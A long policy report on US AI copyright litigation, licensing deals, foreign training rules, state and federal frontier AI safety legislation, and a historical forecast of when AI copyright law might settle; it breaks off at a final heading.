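On September 1, 2026, the Department of Justice filed a statement backing OpenAI in its copyright litigation, though Judge Stein does not have to follow it. This appears to be the first time the US government has taken a position in any of the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026).

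The department's lawyers want the court to judge training separately from anything the model later produces. They argue that training shows no text to the public, so it cannot replace the original in the market. They reject the theory of market dilution because nobody owns a genre. The writer Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked. Under Chhabria's reasoning, the lawyers say, she would have been liable to him each time she published.

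They also argue that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that much of the money would go to old media companies with big archives. A licensing requirement, they say, would put American developers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors that ignore American copyright. The brief takes no position on whether a licensing system is practical.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who broadly agrees with the department, thinks it separates training from output too strictly. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He argues that it would be artificial to say the imitations are no evidence of why the developer copied the novels. Sag would still analyse training and output separately, but he would let a developer's conduct at the output stage affect the judgment of the training. This correction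 is sensible, and it would do OpenAI little harm as long as its models rarely reproduce the works they were trained on.

The US Copyright Office had taken a different view in a May 2025 report, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. The report endorsed a version of market dilution while conceding that the theory was "uncharted territory". The White House dismissed the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report came out. President Trump had fired her superior, the Librarian of Congress, the day before the report, so it may not have been the reason. Perlmutter sued, and an appeals court let her stay in the job while the case continued. The Department of Justice told Stein that Perlmutter's reasoning was "threadbare" and deserved no deference.

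OpenAI had lobbied for the government's support, and TechSpot reports that in 2025 the company hoped Trump's AI Action Plan would treat training as fair use. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for AI legislation. It stated there that training on copyrighted material does not break the law, but asked Congress to leave the question to the courts (Giella, 2026, *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*).

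The request favours developers if they expect to win in court, because their opponents are the ones asking for a new law. It would help them less if Stein ruled for the publishers, because developers would then need Congress to act, as cable companies would have if they had lost *Fortnightly*. The framework does suggest that Congress consider letting rights holders bargain collectively without breaking antitrust law, provided any such law does not specify when a developer needs a licence.

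### The bills in Congress

Rights holders often cannot tell whether a developer has used their work. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who suspect that their work was used demand the developer's training records through a court. If the developer refused, a court could presume that it had copied the work. The bill would not change fair use, so it conflicts less with the White House framework than the more ambitious proposals do.

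Two Democrats, Peter Welch and Adam Schiff, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, introduced the TRAIN Act in the Senate in 2025. Madeleine Dean, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House in January 2026. SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the Authors Guild have endorsed it. Blackburn and Schiff represent Tennessee and California, both music-industry states, but Welch and Hawley represent Vermont and Missouri, so home industries don't fully explain the support.

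Giella describes three other measures that would make developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted works:

- The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue a company that used their work or personal data without consent.
- The COPIED Act, which Blackburn sponsors with the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, would protect works that carry a digital record of their origin. Groups representing actors, record companies and newspapers support it.
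- The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a discussion draft by Blackburn. Despite its name, its copyright provisions contradict the president's request that Congress stay out of the question.

Congress has until January 2027 to pass the three bills already introduced. Members could instead wait for the courts, as they did during the Betamax case. Giella also lists a compulsory licence, collective licensing and an opt-out for creators among the options for the next Congress.

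### What the licensing deals show

Some developers have been paying for content while the lawsuits continue. The parties rarely publish their terms, so most of the prices below come from press reports.

| Date | Owner | Developer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Associated Press | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| February 2024 | Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| May 2024 | News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
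| November 2024 | HarperCollins | Microsoft | $5,000 a book for three years, shared with the author |
| May 2025 | *The New York Times* | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| October and November 2025 | Universal and Warner, record companies | Udio and Suno, music generators | Not disclosed |

Rights holders cite these deals as proof that developers can pay and still build models. The *Times* is licensing its articles to one developer while suing another for using them without permission. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency joined a brief in the OpenAI case arguing that licences for AI training are workable.

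But the prices cover more than the right to train. News Corp's deal also lets ChatGPT display its current articles, and a developer might pay for fresh or paywalled material even if training on old articles were free. The Department of Justice makes this point in its brief. The music deals ended lawsuits, so Udio and Suno paid partly to avoid the risk of losing in court.

That risk also affects the price of the other deals. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 40% chance of losing a case that would cost it $100 million. Leaving aside legal fees, it should be willing to pay up to $40 million to avoid the case. If an appeals court then ruled that training was fair use, the same protection would be worth almost nothing. Companies that bought photocopying licences before *Texaco* made a similar calculation. Publishers that sign now are in effect selling part of their claim before they know what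 it is worth.

The deals also favour owners of large collections. A developer can negotiate with News Corp over thousands of articles a week, but finding the author of one old blog post would cost more than the post is worth. Sag accepts that collective licensing works for millions of songs, as ASCAP has shown, but thinks it cannot extend to the billions of works behind the most capable models. He expects a market for especially valuable collections, such as Reddit's, but not for most other works. The existing deals fit that prediction. They suggest that big publishers and record companies have bargaining power, but they are weak evidence that ordinary writers would receive much under a voluntary system.

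### Training rules in other countries

Other governments have given different answers to the question that American judges are deciding.

| Place | May a developer train without permission? | Recent position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, if it has lawful access and the owner has not opted out | Since August 2025, developers must publish a summary of the training data for new general-purpose models |
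| United Kingdom | Not for commercial training, in general | In March 2026 the government postponed reform |
| Germany | As in the rest of the EU | In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained unlawful copies of song lyrics |
| Japan | Yes, even commercially, unless this would unreasonably harm the owner | The exception has been in force since 2019 |
| India | The law is unclear | In December 2025 a government committee proposed a mandatory licence |

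The EU's AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. Mills & Reeve, a British law firm, explained in May 2026 that developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish summaries of their training data. A summary need not list individual works, so an author may still be unable to tell whether a developer used a particular book. The TRAIN Act would give American authors a more direct way to find out.

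The British government originally preferred an opt-out like the EU's. After a consultation, it found no consensus, and in March 2026 it said it would not change the law until it was confident a reform would serve both creators and the economy. The opt-out is no longer its preferred choice but remains possible.

British and German judges have disagreed about what a trained model contains. In the photo agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled in November 2025 that a model is not an infringing copy if it no longer contains the works it learned from. A week later, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court ruled that a model still contained lyrics that it could repeat. The courts had different evidence about different kinds of model, one for images and one for text, so they could both be right on their facts. Neither decision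 was final when issued.

Whether a model counts as a copy affects how much control a country has over training elsewhere. Mills & Reeve note that if Britain requires licences and the United States does not, a developer can train its model in America and offer it in Britain. This should be lawful as long as the *Getty* ruling survives on appeal and the model does not reproduce protected works. If a model does count as a copy, as the Munich court thought, the developer may need permission wherever it uses the model. Britain's power to make developers pay therefore depends partly on the appeal in London and partly on Stein's decision in New York.

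India's proposal is the closest to the settlement of 1909. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully obtained, and owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue to a central body, which would distribute it to rights holders. Congress could set a royalty of two cents per piano roll because a manufacturer knew which song was on each roll and how many copies it had made. Nobody can yet measure how much one novel contributes to a chatbot's answer, so the Indian body would need some other rule for dividing the money, as the American tribunal did for cable fees.

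## Frontier AI rules so far and the coalitions behind them

While American courts decide what developers owe for their training data, legislatures have been writing rules about the harm a finished model could do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the strictest proposals failed. The proposals that became law mostly require what the leading developers already do.

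### Europe's duties for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 negotiators hurried to add duties for general-purpose models. The act became law in 2024, and these duties have applied since August 2025.

A developer's duties depend on how much computing went into training the model. Above 10²³ operations, the developer must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵, it must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The European AI Office can apply these stricter duties to a smaller model if it considers the model dangerous enough.

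The act describes these duties only broadly, and the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. The code requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless a model resembles one already considered safe or the developer cannot find qualified experts. Companies complained that this requirement went beyond the act. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the code's working groups, replied that they should not "grade their own homework".

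The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties cover uses such as screening job applicants and are separate from the duties for general-purpose models.

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California came close to enacting a much stricter law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing to train. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut their models down. Companies that rented out computing power would have had duties too. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too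 burdensome at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he also argued a bill limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which recommended more transparency, and Wiener returned with a milder bill, SB 53.

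| Law | Before signature | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose duties | Act proposed April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 |
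| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by early June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 |

New York's act originally differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment brought the act into line with California's within three months, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

### What developers must publish and report

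The main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* lists what the framework must contain in California, including how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

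If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital network, and 30 people died and the damage came to $600 million, the incident would fall below both of California's thresholds. In Europe, one death or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure is enough to make an incident serious.

The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. New York gives developers 72 hours, while California and Illinois usually give 15 days. All three shorten this to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life. The European code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

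Audits have been the hardest duty to get into law. New York's legislators included outside audits in their bill, then dropped them after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, so developers there only have to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

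None of the three states requires official approval before a developer releases a model, and none revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. New York also removed whistleblower protections from its bill, although CSIS considers them an inexpensive and effective safeguard.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. That is a good reason to avoid fixed technical standards, but it does not explain why only the developer should check whether it follows its own plan. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a safety group, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Requiring a company by law to publish its plan makes weak testing easier to see, but someone still has to object before anything changes.

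KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* suggests that the three states could together set a national standard without Congress. That is plausible because a developer is unlikely to write one safety framework for Illinois and another for Ohio.

### Voluntary testing and a forced withdrawal

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override such laws. It called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

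The administration became more concerned about safety in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were considering an order under which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed in early June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to a model before release.

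On June 12 the government went much further, using export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims one.

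The withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, but it was a stronger intervention than any state law allows. Congress had not voted on it, and other developers had no published standard they could follow to avoid the same treatment. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI cited the episode as proof that the country needs a federal law with clear legal limits.

### The federal proposals

Four proposals published between June and October 2026 would give the federal government a permanent role, and all would override at least some state laws.

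| Proposal | Federal control over models | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Published frameworks and audits | Three-year ban on rules for AI development |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Audits, outside verifiers and emergency orders | Ban on new duties about catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft, September | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
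| Anthropic's draft, October | Government may block a model through a court | Overrides some state laws |

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released the 269-page June draft with four colleagues, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. States could still regulate how people use AI.

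Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the minimum standard set by states into a "federal ceiling". His group had already begun running advertisements in Trahan's home state against preemption.

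In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) counts five original cosponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how duties would increase with a developer's size:

- Any developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents.
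- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published framework and an annual audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, it would have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate.

The verifier would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If it found an imminent danger, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a fresh finding. A developer that defied a provisional order for its full term could owe $450 million for a single violation.

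King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because verifiers could adapt their judgments as models change. But developers would choose and pay the verifiers. In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that no independent private market for such checks exists yet, so the government should do the checking at first. The bill requires an annual study of how independent the verifiers are, which is a partial acknowledgment of the problem.

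The Senate draft is less developed. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

Anthropic's bill became public in October, when Politico published a confidential version that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

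Like the copyright bills, the FRONTIER Act expires in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### Developers, investors and safety groups

Large developers generally want one national rule, but they disagree about how strict it should be. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic helped weaken the bill, then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and later endorsed SB 53. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that only the federal government has the classified intelligence and weapons expertise needed to judge the worst risks. The argument is fair, though a single federal rule would also suit a company that finds state laws inconvenient.

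Developers have had the clearest influence on the text of these laws. In 2025 Anthropic published a model framework for legislators, built around disclosure by the largest developers, and the state laws have a similar core. CSIS describes governments and companies as developing the rules together, with many of the same companies, academics and campaigners involved in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels.

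Other businesses have mostly opposed strict rules. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which it said would have stifled innovation (CalChamber 2024). Investors have also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in February 2026.

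Safety groups want outside checks and mostly oppose preemption, but they disagree on how much to concede. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", while the Institute for Law & AI would accept a federal law that overrode fewer state rules and gave federal officials somewhat more power. Unions and consumer groups tend to care more about jobs, children and fraud than about catastrophic risk. They have joined safety groups against preemption because a broad version would block state laws on all of these subjects.

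### Hollywood's letter for SB 1047

Creative workers' most visible intervention in AI safety had little apparent effect. In September 2024 more than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams, Shonda Rhimes and Mahershala Ali, sent Newsom a letter urging him to sign SB 1047, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed the letter, as Government Technology reports, and the union sent its own.

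In their letter, quoted by the Daily Dot, the signatories said the bill was "not about protecting artists" but about everyone. They also reminded Newsom that they had voted for him. He vetoed the bill five days later.

The same union did much better with bills about its own members. SAG-AFTRA had made two California bills a priority. One restricts contracts that allow a studio to replace a performer's work with a digital replica, and the other protects performers who have died. Newsom signed both at the union's headquarters on September 17, 2024, with its president, Fran Drescher, beside him.

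Newsom may have found it easier to veto SB 1047 because he had already given performers what they most wanted, but there is no direct evidence of this. SB 1047 also had much richer opponents than the replica bills did. In *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, blamed the veto for losing the country's best chance at AI safeguards. The performers' letter is best counted as an endorsement, because it added famous names to a campaign that safety groups had started, and no provision of SB 1047 or SB 53 is known to come from it.

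### How the moratorium lost 99–1

Creative groups had more influence the next year, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, suggested the idea at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. On May 22 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

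The next day 33 creative organisations wrote to Senate leaders. They included SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy, the musicians' union and songwriters' groups. In the Human Artistry Campaign's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they warned that the moratorium would endanger state laws against deepfakes of real people's voices or faces. They also said it would block laws that require developers to disclose their training data, and argued that without those laws artists could not prove that anyone had used their work. They complained that the measure would remove state protections without replacing them, though they did not object to federal rules in principle.

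The Senate's rules allow only budget measures in this kind of bill, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal grants. States that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million for AI projects. Opponents warned that the wording also put $42 billion in broadband money at risk, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). The possible loss gave rural states a reason to object even if they did not want to regulate AI.

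Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the loudest Republican opponent of the moratorium. In 2024 her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. The country music industry had championed the law. Over the last weekend in June, Cruz offered her a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children and performers.

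Even a state law that fit the exemptions could fail if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued, for example, that checking every song its model produced against the voices of all living singers was too burdensome. Advocacy groups said Tennessee could lose its protections for children and artists because of this loophole. Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night and joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

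*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that the Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

The margin overstates how strong the opposition had been. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, the amendment to remove it needed four Republican votes. Blackburn and Collins provided two of them. Cruz said his compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed, and the head of a children's advocacy group agreed that a few hours earlier the moratorium had seemed likely to survive. Once its defeat was clear, senators had little reason to vote to keep it.

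There is good evidence that the music industry affected the negotiations. Cruz wrote an exemption for the law the industry had championed, which he is unlikely to have done unless Blackburn cared about it. Blackburn told the Senate that states were "protecting our entertainers", and she also mentioned "creators" when she explained why the compromise was unacceptable. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) names Tennessee's AI laws as one of her two main motives.

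Her other motive was children's online safety, which she had worked on for years. Parents whose children had died after online harm lobbied against the moratorium, as did more than 100 consumer and children's groups. A majority of Republican governors signed a letter against it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. Their opposition made it safer for other Republicans to oppose a measure that the administration favoured. When Politico asked Blackburn why the deal had collapsed, she did not explain, according to StateScoop.

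Creative groups quickly claimed some of the credit. The RIAA (2025) praised Blackburn and Cantwell for protecting artists, and National Law Review's *NAVA On Board with TRAIN Act* shows that the voice actors' association counted the result among its advocacy wins. These statements show what the groups wanted but are weak evidence that they changed the outcome. The exemption for the ELVIS Act is much better evidence. The music industry probably helped turn Blackburn against the moratorium, and her opposition was important, but creative groups could not have defeated the moratorium alone.

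The vote mattered for safety law even though few of the creative groups' arguments were about catastrophic risk. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December. California might have given up federal grants and passed its law anyway, but smaller states would have found that harder.

### Training data in the preemption fight

The June 2026 draft brought the dispute back to the creative industries' main concern. Trahan's office said the draft would override AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The 33 groups had tried to protect this kind of law a year earlier.

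The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers only duties about catastrophic risk, so it would apparently leave AB 2013 in force. Creative groups can claim at most part of the credit for narrowing the clause, since unions, safety groups and House Democrats had all attacked the earlier, broader version.

Copyright industries have also found allies among AI developers on digital replicas, an issue that threatens developers' business less. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act passes Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that the committee unanimously approved a federal bill against unauthorised replicas. OpenAI, YouTube and IBM support the bill, as do record companies, film studios and SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI can accept limits on imitating a singer's voice and still train on copyrighted work, whereas disclosing its training data could help copyright owners sue it.

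## How long settlement took, who won and on what terms

Most of the older copyright disputes are over, so we can compare how long they took, who gained and what the winners got. The six disputes become eleven cases when radio's use of songs is counted separately from its use of recordings, and each home recorder and internet service is counted individually. The durations below are measured from the technology's arrival in the mass market and rounded to the nearest year.

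| Dispute and starting year | First high-court ruling | First statute | Last change | Who came out ahead | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano rolls and records, 1901 | 7 | 8 | 70 | Independent roll and record makers, though composers gained an income | Compulsory licence for songs; control over copying of new recordings from 1971 |
| Songs on the radio, 1924 | 1 | 52 | 52 | Songwriters and music publishers | Blanket licences at fees a court can set |
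| Recordings on the radio, 1924 | 16 | 71 | 71 | Broadcasters | AM and FM stations pay nothing; digital services pay |
| Cable television, 1960 | 8 | 16 | 16 or 32 | Cable companies and film owners | Compulsory licence |
| Photocopying, 1960 | 13 | 16 | 34 | Libraries, then publishers in their dispute with companies | Limited free copying for libraries; collective licences for companies |
| Music cassettes, 1966 | 18 | 26 | 18 or 26 | Electronics makers and home tapers | No payment |
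| Video recorders, 1975 | 8 | 23 | 8 | Electronics makers, shops and viewers | Fair use |
| File sharing, 1999 | 6 | Already in force | 12 or 27 | Record companies, film studios and music publishers | Main services shut down |
| Streaming, 2001 | None | 17 | 17 | Streaming services and music publishers | Blanket compulsory licence for songs |
| Book scanning, 2004 | 10 | None | 11 | Google and university libraries | Fair use |
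| User uploads, 2005 | 7 | Already in force | 8 | Internet and telephone companies | Safe harbour |

Some of these dates are judgment calls. The cable dispute is counted from 1960, when cable had about 650,000 subscribers, and its second end date is the 1992 law that let broadcasters charge cable systems. For music cassettes, the later end date is the 1992 act that protected people who taped music at home, and for file sharing it is the *Cox* decision of 2026. The figure for songs on the radio leaves out later changes to the antitrust decrees.

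Copyright owners gained licence income in five of the eleven cases: piano rolls, songs on the radio, cable, office photocopying and streaming. In another five, the disputed use stayed mostly free. File sharing was the only case in which the main companies closed. Entrants who avoided paying often had allies outside their own industry, such as the viewers and shops that backed Sony. The file-sharing companies were popular, but that alone was not enough to keep them open.

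Congress took at least 16 years to pass its first statute on a technology already in wide use, except in 1909, when it took no more than eight. It moved faster when a technology had few users to object. It legislated for digital audio tape two years after the recorders reached American shops, and the 1998 safe harbours were in force before Napster or YouTube existed. The 1995 act on digital radio also covered recordings on streaming services that did not exist yet, so in 2018 Congress only had to deal with the underlying songs.

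### Rosenblatt and Singer's six durations

For six ways of distributing music, Rosenblatt and Singer measured the time from mass-market arrival to the last change in the law, excluding failed bills. The last column below applies each duration to generative AI, starting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Technology | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years | Equivalent date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
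| Phonograph records | 1901, mass production | 1971, Sound Recording Act | 70 | 2092 |
| Radio | 1924, national networks | 1995, royalties for digital radio | 71 | 2093 |
| Home taping | 1966, music cassettes | 1984, *Sony* | 18 | 2040 |
| Digital files | 1999, Napster | 2011, *Capitol v. MP3Tunes* | 12 | 2034 |
| Streaming | 2001, first licensed services | 2018, Music Modernization Act | 17 | 2039 |
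| User uploads | 2005, YouTube | 2013, second trial ruling for YouTube | 8 | 2030 |

The table gives 2011 as the end date for digital files because of a ruling on MP3Tunes, which let customers store their music online and download it to their other devices. Capitol Records had sued the company in 2007, and the trial judge held that the 1998 safe harbour covered the storage feature, though the company was liable for other things. Apple had bought a licence for a similar service, but Amazon and Google had not, and after the ruling they could safely carry on without one. Trial rulings do not bind other courts, so the law was less firmly settled in 2011, and after the 2013 ruling for YouTube, than the table suggests.

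The article dates the Betamax suit to 1978 instead of 1976 and places the Napster appeal in New York instead of California. Neither error affects the durations.

Rosenblatt and Singer find that disputes have generally become shorter over time, and they think one reason is that copyright owners stop fighting once their income moves to a newer technology. Compact discs drew listeners away from cassettes, and streaming later drew them away from downloads. In the five years or so after the MP3Tunes ruling, streaming revenue grew more than fivefold while download revenue fell by almost half. In *The Past is Prologue*, Peters (2025) quotes the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, who wrote when ruling for the file-sharing company Grokster that "time and market forces often provide equilibrium". The Supreme Court reversed that decision the next year, so the record companies did not have to rely on the market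 alone.

After ChatGPT's release, the copyright industries turned most of their lobbying to AI, which drew attention away from the dispute over user uploads. Record companies had kept asking Congress for changes long after 2013. A 2021 proposal would have required platforms to keep a work down once its owner had sent a notice about it. A 2022 bill would have had the Copyright Office choose anti-piracy technology for platforms to accommodate. Both failed against opposition from technology companies.

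Copyright owners may have to wait a long time for something to replace AI in the same way. Rosenblatt and Singer point out that similar gaps separated cassettes from compact discs, compact discs from Napster, and YouTube from the first popular AI music generators. Each gap was 16 or 17 years, so another would put the next big disruption in the late 2030s. Rosenblatt and Singer suggest that lawsuits and business deals may end the AI dispute instead.

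### A forecast for AI copyright

The six disputes took 8, 12, 17, 18, 70 and 71 years to settle. Counting from November 2022, the shortest duration would put an AI settlement in November 2030, and the median, 17.5 years, would put it in May 2040. The mean is almost 33 years, or 2055, but records and radio, the two longest, account for most of it. Without those two, the median falls to 14.5 years, or May 2037.

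One of the six disputes had settled by year 8, which suggests about a 17% chance of settling that early. But a simple proportion can mislead with so few cases. For example, no dispute had settled by year 7, so the proportion would give a 0% chance of settling by then, even though it is possible. Laplace's rule corrects for this by adding two imaginary cases, one that settled in time and one that did not. If *s* of *n* cases settled in time, the estimate is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). Here that is 2/8, or a 25% chance that AI copyright law will settle by November 2030.

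The same calculation gives 37.5% by November 2034, 50% by November 2039 and 62.5% by November 2040. It then stays at 62.5% until 2092, because no dispute in the sample ended between its 18th and 70th years. The gap comes from having only six cases and is not a prediction that the law will stay unchanged for half a century.

Four years have passed since ChatGPT's release without a settlement. This does not change the estimate, because all six older disputes also lasted more than four years.

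### How much the forecast depends on the cases

Different choices about the cases and their dates move the median by more than a decade.

| Cases used | Median duration | Median date | Chance of settlement by November 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and Singer's six | 17.5 years | 2040 | 25% |
| The four since 1966 | 14.5 years | 2037 | 33% |
| The six plus photocopying | 18 years | 2040 | 22% |
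| The six, with streaming starting in 2011 | 15 years | 2037 | 38% |
| The six, with home taping ending in 1992 | 21.5 years | 2044 | 25% |
| The six, with digital files ending in 2026 | 22.5 years | 2045 | 25% |
| All eleven, using the earlier end dates | 17 years | 2039 | 23% |
| All eleven, using the later end dates | 27 years | 2049 | 23% |

Rosenblatt's shorter version for the Copyright Clearance Center gives a figure of 36 years for photocopying, measured from the first Xerox office copier, which he dates to 1959, to the end of the *Texaco* case in 1995. Including this figure barely changes the median.

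The start date for streaming matters more. Rosenblatt and Singer start in 2001, when the first licensed services opened, although they acknowledge that these services had limited popularity for their first decade. For records, they start when mass production began. If they had done the same for streaming and started with Spotify's American launch in 2011, the law would have taken 7 years to settle. That would be the new minimum, and applying it to AI would give a settlement date of 2029.

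If *Cox* counts as the last change, the dispute over digital files that began with Napster lasted 27 years instead of 12, and the downward trend in durations looks weaker. Other recent disputes that appear settled could also reopen.

If radio counts as unsettled because AM and FM stations still pay nothing for recordings, that dispute has lasted 102 years. Counting it this way does not change the median, since radio is already among the longest cases, but AI copyright law might also remain unsettled for longer than anyone plans ahead.

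The cases also overlap. The MP3Tunes and YouTube rulings both applied the 1998 safe harbours, so both outcomes depend partly on the same statute.

Even if the cases were independent, the estimate of 25% would be very uncertain. Under the assumptions behind Laplace's rule, there is a 90% chance that the true figure lies between about 5% and 52%. The record is good evidence that AI copyright law will probably not settle by 2030, but much weaker evidence for any particular year after that.

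Settlement time also varied by place. Rosenblatt and Singer count 8 years for user uploads in the United States. In the European Union, the same dispute took 14 years if it ended with the 2019 directive, or 19 if it ended in 2024, when the last member states put the directive into national law.

### A statute in three years

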